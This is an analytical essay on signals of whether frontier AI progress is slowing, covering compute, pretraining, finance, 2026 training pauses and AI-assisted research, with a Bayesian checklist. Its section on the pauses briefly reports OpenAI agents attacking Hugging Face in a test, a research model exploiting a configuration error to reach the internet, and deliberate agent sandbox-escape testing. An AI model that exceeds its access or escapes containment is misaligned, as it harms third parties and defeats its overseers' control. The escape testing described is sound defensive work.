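If every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount of ability, the annual gain from RL falls by more than 60% between year 2 and year 5, even though RL works as well as ever and the total budget keeps growing. Someone who looked only at benchmark scores would probably report diminishing returns.

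The post's best guess was that growth in time horizons would slow during 2026 and return in 2027 to the old pace of doubling every seven months. Models would still be two years ahead of the earlier trend, because two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old pace would have.

One commenter thought the slowdown had already begun, because METR's 80% time horizons rose quickly up to o3 and then appeared to return to their earlier slope. This is weak evidence because METR's 80% estimates depend heavily on the choice of curve. Another commenter passed on a friend's suspicion that noise had instead inflated the newest 50% horizons.

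The most direct test would be to track the share of training compute that goes to RL in successive flagship models. If that share levelled off and capability growth fell soon afterwards, the argument would be much stronger. It would be weaker if the share stayed level for a year and models kept improving at the recent pace with no other source of gains.

Companies rarely publish that share, so the evidence has to come from benchmark scores, which so far go against the forecast. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion, a seven-month doubling time corresponds to seven or eight ECI points a year. The record score rose by about 19 points between December 2025 and November 2026, though that figure is approximate because Epoch AI changed its scoring method.

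The forecast can fail even if the argument about RL is right, because companies may have found gains elsewhere. RL could also have contributed to the earlier speedup, since according to METR's account of Anthropic, causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025.

### The argument from the cost of running models

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that recent gains came mainly from extra inference (the computation a model does each time someone uses it). If he is right, gains should shrink once adding more inference costs too much.

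Raising spending from ten cents a task to $10 is easy, and customers may accept $100 for valuable work. Two more tenfold increases would bring the price to $10,000, more than a person would charge for many tasks. Redwood Research estimated that models cost about 3% of what a human would on tasks they complete half the time. This suggests costs could still have risen 33-fold before reaching the human level, which would take a little over three years if the ratio to human cost tripled every year.

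If Ord is right, new models should do little better than old ones on the same budget, and the cost of record scores should rise relative to the cost of human work.

The evidence from 2026 mostly counts against inference as the main driver, though much of it comes from OpenAI. The company says that GPT-6.2 Astra does better than its predecessor with fewer tokens. Its base models have also become much better at predicting text, which longer reasoning can't explain. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* points out that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, doesn't lower perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text). None of this rules out the slowdown that Ord expects in 2027.

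### A plateau in pretraining that ended

The same post has the best public data on whether pretraining, the first stage of training, has reached a limit. It reports models' log perplexity, which falls as their predictions improve. On OpenAI's current main dataset, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 was the first to produce what the company calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

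Most of the improvement since GPT-4 is recent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads OpenAI's perplexity chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026. The drop from about 0.91 to 0.76 is nearly twice the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

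Reasoning models improved quickly during the years in which these figures show a plateau, so AI progress as a whole had not stalled. Pretraining had probably not reached its limit either, although someone who saw only these figures in late 2025 could reasonably have concluded that it had. GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, was an exception to the plateau and scored about the same as GPT-5.5 did 14 months later. Larger models could still predict better, so the plateau may partly reflect OpenAI's decision to build most of its products on smaller ones.

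Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is a measurement artefact. One possible source is the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new pieces were 10% longer on average and OpenAI didn't correct for this, a real improvement from 0.91 to 0.83 would have shown up as no change. But a single switch in 2024 can't explain the fall in 2026. thezvi doubts that the shape is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits its test data are limited. The data also come from OpenAI's internal codebase, so they may be a poor guide to other kinds of text.

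OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. That explanation doesn't fit a technical limit on progress, but it does mean that a shortage of compute could slow OpenAI down.

Evidence from Anthropic also points away from a technical limit. METR saw no sign of major constraints on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR isn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of these constraints changed several times during the assessment.

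### Compute, power and money

Scarce inputs should matter more with every year of growth. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on the computers for its largest training run and quadruples its compute every year, while better chips cut the price of each unit of compute by 30% a year. Its bill grows 2.8-fold a year and reaches about $1.7 trillion after five years. *METR Time Horizons* likewise says that the scale-up can't continue much past 2030, because it would cost trillions of dollars.

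Physical limits may take effect sooner than financial ones. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and the data centres that house them need as much electricity as a town. Memory factories, power stations and grid connections all take years to build, so a shortage of any of them would ease slowly. A memory shortage would show up as fewer AI chips being built and higher memory prices, including for makers of phones and laptops, whereas a power shortage would leave companies with chips in storage that they can't switch on.

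Of the inputs, finance tightened most visibly in 2026. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) puts AI-related borrowing at more than $500 billion for the year. The largest cloud companies borrowed $279 billion of that, more than two and a half times their total for all of 2025.

Lenders have become choosier about whom they fund. Over three months, the extra interest they wanted for the risk of lending to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, rose by 5.57 percentage points, compared with 1.78 points for the software company Oracle. On $10 billion of new debt, CoreWeave's increase would add $557 million a year in interest.

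Costly credit affects the frontier only after a delay, because data centres under construction usually already have their funding. If lenders pulled back now, compute would probably grow more slowly in 2028 than in 2027. Costly credit is also an ambiguous signal, because lenders may charge more either when many companies want to borrow at once or when they doubt that better models will earn enough to repay the debt. Only doubts about repayment would suggest diminishing returns, and those returns would be commercial rather than technical.

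Strong sales can also leave a company short of compute for research, even when chips are not scarce. According to Világgazdaság, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with 27% going to serving paying customers and 73% to training, research, free users and other uses. If paid use doubled and total spending stayed the same, paying customers would account for 54%, and spending on everything else would have to fall by 37%, which could slow research.

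### The pauses of 2026

Several training pauses followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The last column shows how much progress the frontier would normally make in the time lost, at 14 ECI points a year.

| When | Company | What it stopped | Length | Normal progress in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | RL training aimed at deployment | Two weeks | 0.5 points |
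| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | 0.4 points |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | 1.6 points |

OpenAI announced a pause on 18 August, as Axios reported, and also kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic described its own measures in a post on 31 August. They concerned RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, so they restricted only part of Anthropic's training.

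OpenAI paused frontier AI training in September after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that RL training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 47 days after the restart.

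Anthropic's delay is longer and affects an earlier stage of development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by its chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), called for companies to improve their models more slowly, but not to halt training or technical progress. His late-November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), repeats that a full stop would be infeasible and undesirable, but argues that the industry must slow down enough to proceed safely.

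Press accounts of the second essay agree that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic moved it from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January.

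METR's findings make it less likely that Anthropic is presenting a technical problem as a safety measure, because METR staff had been inside the company until 29 October and saw no strong diminishing returns. The announcement is weaker evidence of restraint, because it didn't obviously cost the company much. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day, and Világgazdaság argues that slower development could make the company more profitable. Spare computing capacity would be a useful check, because a company that has really paused can give its idle computers to customers or safety research, while a company facing a shortage has none to spare.

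### How a pause could look like a plateau

Each of these pauses is too short to detect on the ECI. Even at Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year, six weeks of progress is only 3.3 points, about the margin of error on a single model's score. The real loss may be smaller, because researchers can keep designing experiments and studying existing models while a large training run waits.

Pauses are easier to see as gaps between releases. Suppose a model that would have beaten Claude Fable 5.2 on 1 February 2027 comes out six weeks late. The record would have stood for 126 days instead of 84. That would be the longest gap of the reasoning era, even though the new model was no worse than planned. If two or three companies had similar delays, the public chart could stay flat for most of the winter.

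Such a gap would appear well after the pause that caused it. Anthropic's delay would move its next release from about mid-February to early April if a model takes three months from the start of pretraining to release, or from mid-May to early July if it takes six. A flat record in January 2027 would therefore be more likely to come from OpenAI's earlier pauses, longer safety testing or chance than from Anthropic's postponed pretraining.

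After a pause ends, the frontier is a few weeks behind its old trend line but rising at the old rate. Moving staff off capabilities work lowers the rate itself for as long as they stay away. Mathur reports that Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, and is now moving more than 100 others. The effect on capabilities could outlast the six-week delay, though its size is hard to guess without knowing how many researchers remain.

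Restraint could also become permanent policy. Amodei's second essay proposes laws that would set speed limits on AI-driven research. OpenAI proposes common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would agree not to exceed until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

A limit agreed by all companies would be the easiest form of restraint to mistake for a technical ceiling, because every company would stop at about the same level. Two signs would help to distinguish them. Base models would cluster just short of a published threshold, which would be unlikely if the limit were technical. Unless the agreement also covered reasoning and agentic tasks, scores on those tasks could keep rising, because a company can improve them without lowering perplexity.

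### AI assistance as an offset

AI's growing role in research counteracts a slowdown and can hide a weakness in any of these areas. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimates imply that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast by October, so much of the benefit must come from AI helping with work that people lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI contributes mainly as an assistant and not yet on its own.

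Steady progress can hide falling returns to research effort if automated labour grows fast enough. Suppose each year's improvement takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the last, and AI raises a company's effective research labour by the same factor each year until the third, when its contribution levels off.

| Year | Effort needed for 14 points | Effective labour | Points gained | Points gained without AI |
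|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 14 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.25 | 9.3 | 4.1 |

The benchmark curve is straight for three years, even though each unit of effort brings less than half as much progress by the end of year 3 as it did at the start. The slowdown appears only in year 4, when AI stops adding labour. To see the problem in year 2, an outsider would need to know how much research effort went into each improvement, including the work done by AI agents.

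Each improvement makes the models better researchers but also uses up some of the easier ideas, and whether such a process speeds up or fades depends on which effect is larger. If a gain of 14 points multiplies effective labour by 1.3 while the next gain takes 1.5 times as much effort, progress slows, though less than it would without AI. If it multiplies labour by 1.7 instead, progress accelerates. AI can therefore speed up research substantially without starting a process that sustains itself.

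AI has sped up research sooner than some informed people expected. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. *METR Time Horizons* projected a twofold speedup at around the time models could do tasks that take a person six months, which on the fast trend would have been early 2028. By October 2026, METR's central estimate of AI's effect at Anthropic was already most of the way to a twofold speedup.

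Developers disagree about how much of the recent acceleration AI explains. Amodei's September essay attributes the faster progress since the summer primarily to AI's growing ability to build its successors, and METR found that this ability accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration. But McCandlish writes in a post in ETV Bharat that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. OpenAI says automation has played only a minor role in its pretraining gains so far.

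OpenAI argues that this could change quickly, and that AI might produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics. But it concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. Experiments take computing power, so automated researchers with plenty of ideas could still have to wait for chips.

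## Weighing the signals together, tested on past alarms

Signals of a slowdown tend to arrive together. In a bad quarter, a company's flagship model is late, its staff tell reporters they are disappointed, and it releases only cheap models. Someone who counts each signal as independent evidence will usually become too confident that progress is slowing.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Suppose a reader is 20% confident that the frontier is slowing, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Three signals then appear. The likelihood ratios here are invented for illustration:

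- staff at a leading company say its new model is disappointing (ratio 3)
- the company postpones the model's release (ratio 2)
- its competitors release only cheap models for two months (ratio 1.2)

If the signals are independent, the odds of a slowdown become 0.25 × 3 × 2 × 1.2 = 1.8, which is a probability of about 64%.

But one failed training run could both disappoint the staff and delay the release. If the delay adds no evidence beyond the staff's disappointment, only the larger of the two likelihood ratios counts. The odds are then 0.25 × 3 × 1.2 = 0.9, a probability of about 47%, so the three signals no longer make a slowdown more likely than not.

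The truth usually lies between these two figures, because a shared cause rarely explains everything. The general rule is to ask how much likelier each signal is under a slowdown, given the signals already counted:

odds after = odds before × ratio(A) × ratio(B, given A) × ratio(C, given A and B)

Suppose that once staff have complained, a postponement follows 54% of the time if progress is slowing and 45% of the time if it isn't. The postponement's likelihood ratio then falls from 2 to 1.2, and the estimated probability that progress is slowing comes to about 52%.

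Signals about AI progress often share causes. One withheld model can flatten every public curve, lengthen the gap between records and leave mostly cheap models among the releases. Journalists rely on overlapping sources and follow up each other's stories. Commentators also reuse old evidence, sometimes citing last year's disappointing training run to explain this year's disappointing launch. Evidence for acceleration has the same problem, since one strong unreleased model can raise internal benchmark scores, staff enthusiasm and executives' forecasts.

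### Where a prior could come from

The 20% was a guess, and the history of other technologies offers a starting point for a better estimate. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers 11 series of measurements, such as bridge spans and the efficiency of steam power plants. The series contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which averaged 21 years.

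The crewed altitude record did not rise for 16 years after 1935, and after rising again it stopped in 1970 and was still unbroken in 2023. The land speed record stalled for 12 years from 1909, for 24 years from 1939 and for 27 years from 1970. A long stall can also follow rapid progress. Lasers helped raise the record for the brightest artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, but it then did not rise for 19 years.

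These figures support two very different priors. The technologies spent about 45% of the time on a plateau, so that is the chance of finding one stuck in a year picked at random. But they had about 460 years of progress between them and 18 stops, so a technology that was still advancing had only about a 4% chance of stopping in any given year. The 4% is the better match for AI, whose frontier was rising until recently. The choice matters a great deal, as the same three signals show:

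| Prior | If the signals are independent | If staff complaints and the delay share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 23% | 13% |
| 20% | 64% | 47% |
| 45% | 85% | 75% |

Progress can slow without stopping, so the right prior for an AI slowdown is probably above 4%. The historical cases can't narrow it down much further, because AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye and did no statistical analysis. Those plateaus also all lasted at least five years, whereas people argue about AI progress over quarters.

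Many of the plateaus also had causes with no close equivalent in AI. Several coincided with the Second World War, and cheap fuel may have removed the reason to build more efficient tractors. The altitude record stopped rising because governments lost interest in sending people to the Moon, not because rockets had reached a limit.

One of AI Impacts' suggested explanations does fit AI fairly well. In this account, engineers improve a basic design until they reach its best version, and progress then stops until someone finds a new design. Reasoning models took over in much the same way when pretraining slowed.

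Past scares about AI could also provide a starting probability. The AI Daily Brief's *The Annual AI Slowdown Panic is Here* (2026), from a podcast that is optimistic about AI, lists one for each year: ChatGPT's first month of falling use in 2023, the "pre-training wall" in 2024, and GPT-5's reception in 2025. If all three were false alarms, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each outcome, gives a (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 20% chance that the next one is real. This estimate is weak because the podcast chose the cases and the 2023 scare was about usage. The 20% also already accounts for the fact that people are alarmed, so a reader who starts from it shouldn't treat the press coverage as a new signal.

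### Late 2024: Orion and the limits of pretraining

In November 2024, The Information published Stephanie Palazzolo's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) summarised it on 9 November. Employees who tested OpenAI's next flagship model, codenamed Orion, found it better than the company's existing models, but the gain was smaller than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Orion might not be reliably better at coding. Within days, Reuters and Bloomberg reported diminishing returns at other leading companies too.

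TIME magazine found public signs that pointed the same way. Anthropic had said in June that it would update its largest model, Opus, later that year, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now declined to give a date. Google had not updated its largest model, Gemini Ultra. Gary Marcus told the magazine that progress seemed stuck.

The reports on Orion were good evidence about pretraining, because employees had nothing obvious to gain by calling their own model disappointing. The widely repeated detail that Orion had matched GPT-4 after only 20% of its training was much weaker evidence, because a larger model should also overtake its predecessor early if scaling is working well. Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) reported this detail and inferred that the remaining 80% of training would add little.

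The lack of new flagship models was also weak evidence of a slowdown. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told TIME that GPT-4 had come out 33 months after GPT-3 and used about 100 times as much computing power. Only 19 months had passed since GPT-4, and another hundredfold increase might take a million chips, more than any existing cluster had. A long wait was therefore likely whether or not progress was slowing. Sevilla also thought that staff at the companies had expected far too much, so ordinary progress would disappoint them.

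Anthropic told TIME it had seen no deviation from scaling laws, the formulas that predict how models improve with more data and computing power, but it would probably have said so whether or not it was true. The best evidence against a slowdown was OpenAI's first public reasoning model, o1-preview, which did better than GPT-4o on several benchmarks but worse on others.

Treating the three news reports as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 3 each, would raise a reader's probability from 20% to 87%. But the companies may all have reached the same limit of pretraining, so the reports may be evidence of a single fact. Counting them once, then multiplying by 1.2 for the missing flagships and 0.5 for o1-preview, gives about 31%.

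Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor came close to that position in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (18 December 2024). They accepted that companies had trained larger models and not released them, and offered three possible reasons: technical failures during training, results too underwhelming to release, and long attempts to improve such results with fine-tuning. They concluded that it was too early to declare model scaling dead.

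They also expected rapid short-term gains from inference scaling, mostly on problems with clear correct answers. Reasoning models were poor agents at the time. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the best agent scored 38% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 24% with o1-mini. The essay described the likely causes as fairly straightforward to fix, and progress on agentic tests over the next two years proved this assessment right.

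The developer Simon Willison recommended the essay the next day. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Willison, 2024), he took the lack of a convincing leap since GPT-4 as a sign that scaling no longer worked as it had. OpenAI announced o3 a day later, on 20 December.

The essay's advice to stop deferring to industry insiders looks worse after that, though less than it might seem. Narayanan and colleagues argued that insiders know about unreleased models at most a few months early, which hardly helps with a three-year forecast. That seems correct, but a few months' notice helps a lot in judging whether progress is slowing this quarter.

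Those who raised the alarm were right about pretraining. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and it set no overall record on the ECI. Transformer later gave a partly different explanation for why there had been no much bigger leap. A pretraining run 100 times larger would have needed about 800,000 of the standard chips of the time, running for months. It would probably have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments. On this account, companies had never attempted the next big step.

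The mistake was to treat a limit on pretraining as a limit on progress. Marcus, in *A new AI scaling law shell game*, objected that the industry had quietly replaced one scaling law with three, covering training, post-training and the time a model spends on a problem. This is a fair complaint about the companies' forecasts, because a theory that gains a new law whenever an old one fails can never be proved wrong. But it doesn't change the measured frontier, where a gain counts the same whichever method produced it. The ECI record rose from 136.6 when the Orion story broke to 150.3 a year later, a gain of almost 14 points, whereas non-reasoning models had gained about six a year.

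### Progress that users couldn't see

The journalist Garrison Lovely noticed that the day after OpenAI announced o3, headlines at the New York Times, WIRED, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg still suggested that AI was slowing down.

Lovely (2025), in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, argued that models were improving mostly at work ordinary users never ask for. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions, and by September 2024 o1 outscored human experts. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Meanwhile, people still saw chatbots miscount the letters in "strawberry".

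Some of that evidence was weaker than it looked. Lovely himself attributed much of the progress in programming to better software around the models, and o3's scores came from OpenAI's own tests. Lovely also cited a study of AI-assisted materials scientists that MIT later disavowed.

His main argument has held up well, but it is easy to overuse. If most users wouldn't notice progress, their lack of enthusiasm is about as likely with a slowdown as without one, a likelihood ratio close to 1. That removes a reason to believe in a slowdown but gives no reason to believe in acceleration.

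In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, Lovely said he had been wrong to write in June 2024 that improvements since GPT-4 were only marginal. But his description was reasonable, since the record ECI score had risen by less than four points in those 15 months. He was wrong to expect that the next generation would disappoint too.

### August 2025: the reception of GPT-5

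OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people were underwhelmed. Two weeks later, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport suggested that AI might not improve much for a while. He cited mixed early reviews, a petition by more than 4,000 users to bring back GPT-4o, and a remark by Marcus that he heard few companies calling 2025 models much more useful than 2024 models.

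Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to tuning it. He argued that companies turned to post-training once bigger models stopped bringing large gains, and he expected it to produce better products but no more leaps.

The petition to bring back GPT-4o was the most misleading signal. GPT-4o scored 128.8 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150.0, so the users who wanted the old model back were evidently judging something other than capability, such as the chatbot's manner.

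GPT-5 raised the record on Epoch AI's index by 2.5 points in 58 days, close to the 2.2 points expected at a rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI had not yet published the index in August 2025, so a reader then would have had to infer this from individual tests.

GPT-5 disappointed people partly because they compared it with models a few months old, as the newsletter Generative AI Art pointed out that autumn. Its name suggested a comparison with GPT-4, which it beat by almost 24 points. But nine other models had set records between the two, so nobody experienced the whole gain at once.

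Pretraining had weakened, but someone who had already counted that in late 2024 should have given it a likelihood ratio of 1 in August 2025. With illustrative ratios of 1.5 for a disappointing flagship and 0.8 for a score that matched the trend, a 20% prior probability of a slowdown rises only to 23%.

Little contradicted the sceptics over the next three months. GPT-5 Pro raised the record by only 0.3 points in October. Google's Gemini 3 Pro added 2.8 points on 18 November, and Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* described it as restoring some faith in the industry. The article also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought a wall was clearly possible but unlikely.

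The record was 12.5 points higher a year after GPT-5's release, slightly below the trend but well within the margin of error. In a later study, METR dated the start of Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, less than two months after Newport's essay.

Newport was wrong about the pace, but his point about narrow gains remains relevant. The measured acceleration is concentrated in mathematics and programming, where post-training works best. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.5 set a record that November for time horizon at 50% success but did not improve on older models at 80%. A company that needed reliable work could have taken that result as support for his view.

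### May and June 2026: budgets and data centres

The alarm of 2026 was mainly about money. According to The AI Daily Brief, companies such as Uber had used up a year's budget for AI tokens in about four months. Uber's chief operating officer said the spending had not come with more useful features for customers. A widely shared chart showed that installations of AI coding assistants in VS Code, a popular code editor, had levelled off.

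The chart was the clearest false signal. The AI Daily Brief noted Simon Willison's view that developers were probably leaving VS Code for command-line tools. Daily installations of OpenAI's Codex had risen from 100,000 in January to more than a million.

Strained budgets are harder to interpret, because a company can overspend either because AI disappoints it or because its staff find AI so useful that they can't stop using it. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them roughly tripled each year. That suggests a shortage, but growing use is weak evidence that the best model was improving.

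The alarm got its slogan on 8 June from *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026), by Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the AI industry. According to The Context's summary, *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?*, Zitron argues that AI services would need more than $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify the planned data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic together were heading for about $60 billion in 2026.

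The Context points out that Zitron was writing about revenue growth and said so. Many readers took the title as a claim about the models. Even the revenue slowdown was still a forecast. Todd had calculated that frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI also came up in the debate because it had started renting its data centres to competitors. The Context reports that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for one of them. The writer Martin Alderson thought xAI now resembled a property company with an AI laboratory attached. The rentals may have been a bad sign for xAI's own models, but the computing power went to Anthropic, which set the ECI record the day after Zitron's essay and again in November.

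The capability data of that spring pointed to a steady or rising rate of progress. METR had estimated in January that time horizons since 2023 were doubling every 131 days, down from an earlier estimate of 165. Anthropic's index had jumped with Claude Mythos Preview, though the size of the change depended heavily on where the break in the trend was placed. Forecasting AI Futures reported that growth rose 1.86-fold if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it came at Opus 4.6, one model later. Point Estimate argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on every cyber evaluation the two had in common, which would make Anthropic's jump less exceptional but would not support a slowdown.

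With illustrative likelihood ratios of 1.1 for the financial news and 0.6 for the capability data, a 20% prior probability of a slowdown falls to 14%. The record then rose little until GPT-6 Astra in September. By 9 November it had reached 174, and three of Anthropic's unreleased models had finished training. METR's study, which included those three models, found faster progress.

Zitron's financial argument may still prove correct, since none of these models shows that the data centres will pay for themselves. But his record gives some reason to be cautious about his forecasts. Luu notes in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that Zitron called Meta a dying company in November 2024, and that Meta's revenue then grew by 22% in 2025. Warnings from a commentator who would predict decline in almost any year have a likelihood ratio near 1, as do promises from an executive who would predict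 progress in almost any year, so both are weak evidence.

### How long the answers took

The table shows the number of days from the start of each alarm until a model beat the existing ECI record by at least two points. The two-point threshold excludes small gains that could be noise.

| Alarm | Start | Record at the time | Next clear record | Wait | Later level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | 9 November 2024 | 136.6 | o1, 142.7 | 38 days | 150.3 after a year |
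| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | 103 days | 162.5 after a year |
| Budgets | 27 May 2026 | 161.7 | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | 99 days | 174 after five and a half months |

Waiting about three and a half months would have been enough to rule out a halt in all three cases. Establishing the rate of progress took much longer. METR's first time-horizon paper already suggested that progress had sped up in 2024, but the evidence came from only six models, and *METR Time Horizons* treats the speedup as confirmed only from January 2026, 14 months after the Orion story.

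The release of one strong model can immediately refute a claim that progress has halted, but confirming a slowdown takes longer because no single event can do it. Someone who correctly reported a slowdown would therefore wait six months or more before others could tell they were right. False alarms also get more attention once they are proved wrong, so people dismiss the next sceptic more readily than the evidence warrants.

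The one real lull in recent years, between GPT-4 and the summer of 2024, ended before the Orion story appeared. Press alarms seem to follow bad news about particular training runs and launches, which can come even when progress isn't slow.

All three alarms were wrong about the frontier, but they are a poor test of the likelihood ratios given here, because anyone who picks ratios after the event can make them fit. They are better evidence about whether the signals depend on one another. The Orion calculation went wrong mainly if a reader counted one cause three times, a mistake the reader could have avoided in November 2024.

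### Writing the thresholds down first

To avoid choosing ratios after the event, analysts can write them down before the data arrive, along with which signals share a cause and what result would count as a slowdown.

A threshold needs a stated method of measurement as well as a number. Anthropic's twofold threshold didn't specify how to measure the factor, so people could disagree about whether the company had crossed it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public report in August "overall understates" the acceleration. Brinsa adds that METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

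A useful threshold specifies the measure and its version, the harness, which models count, the starting level and the date when the result will be judged. It should also include a range of results that count as "undecided".

The verdict can depend on the starting level, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a reader in December 2026 takes a gain of 14 ECI points a year as an intact trend and seven as a clear slowdown, and plans to judge in November 2027. Starting from Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174, a record of 188 would mean an intact trend and 181 a clear slowdown. But Fable 5.2 was well above the old trend line, which stood at about 168 when the model came out. Starting from the line, the two figures are 182 and 175. A record of 181 would therefore be a clear slowdown if measured from Fable 5.2's score and almost exactly on trend if measured from the line, and a reader who hadn't chosen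 a starting level beforehand could pick whichever verdict they preferred.

### A checklist

The waiting times are rough, and assume that a reader wants to detect a halving of the rate.

| Signal | Expected if slowing | Expected if intact | Commonest false reading | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records on a broad index | Smaller total gain over several records | Gains add up to the earlier annual rate | Judging the trend by one launch | 6 to 12 months |
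| Several unsaturated tests | All flat, even with larger budgets and better harnesses | Most keep rising | Mistaking a full or faulty test for a stall | Two rounds of flagship models |
| Time horizon | Doubling time lengthens at both 50% and 80% success | Doubling time holds | Trusting estimates near the longest tasks | Over a year, and only with longer tasks |
| Internal results | Unreleased models barely beat public ones at several companies | Unreleased models stay ahead | Treating the failure of one method as the end of progress | 3 to 6 months, until the next models appear |
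| Release lag | Public gains shrink although the lag hasn't grown | Public gains shrink only while the lag grows | Taking a delayed model for a weak one | Until the delayed model or its successor comes out |
| Release mix | Longer gaps between records, no larger gains, and cheap models catching up | Cheap models arrive alongside records | Counting cheap launches | At least 3 to 4 months after the last record |
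| Success at real work | Flat on a fixed set of tasks | Rising on the same tasks | Ignoring changes in which tasks people hand over | 6 months or more |
| Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Shrinks at several companies | Holds steady | Mistaking a pause or a chip shortage for a technical limit | One full generation of models |
| User reactions | Disappointment | Often disappointment too | Judging capability by a chatbot's manner | Waiting doesn't help |
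| Adoption, revenue and budgets | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall | Reading financial trouble as weak models | Waiting doesn't help |
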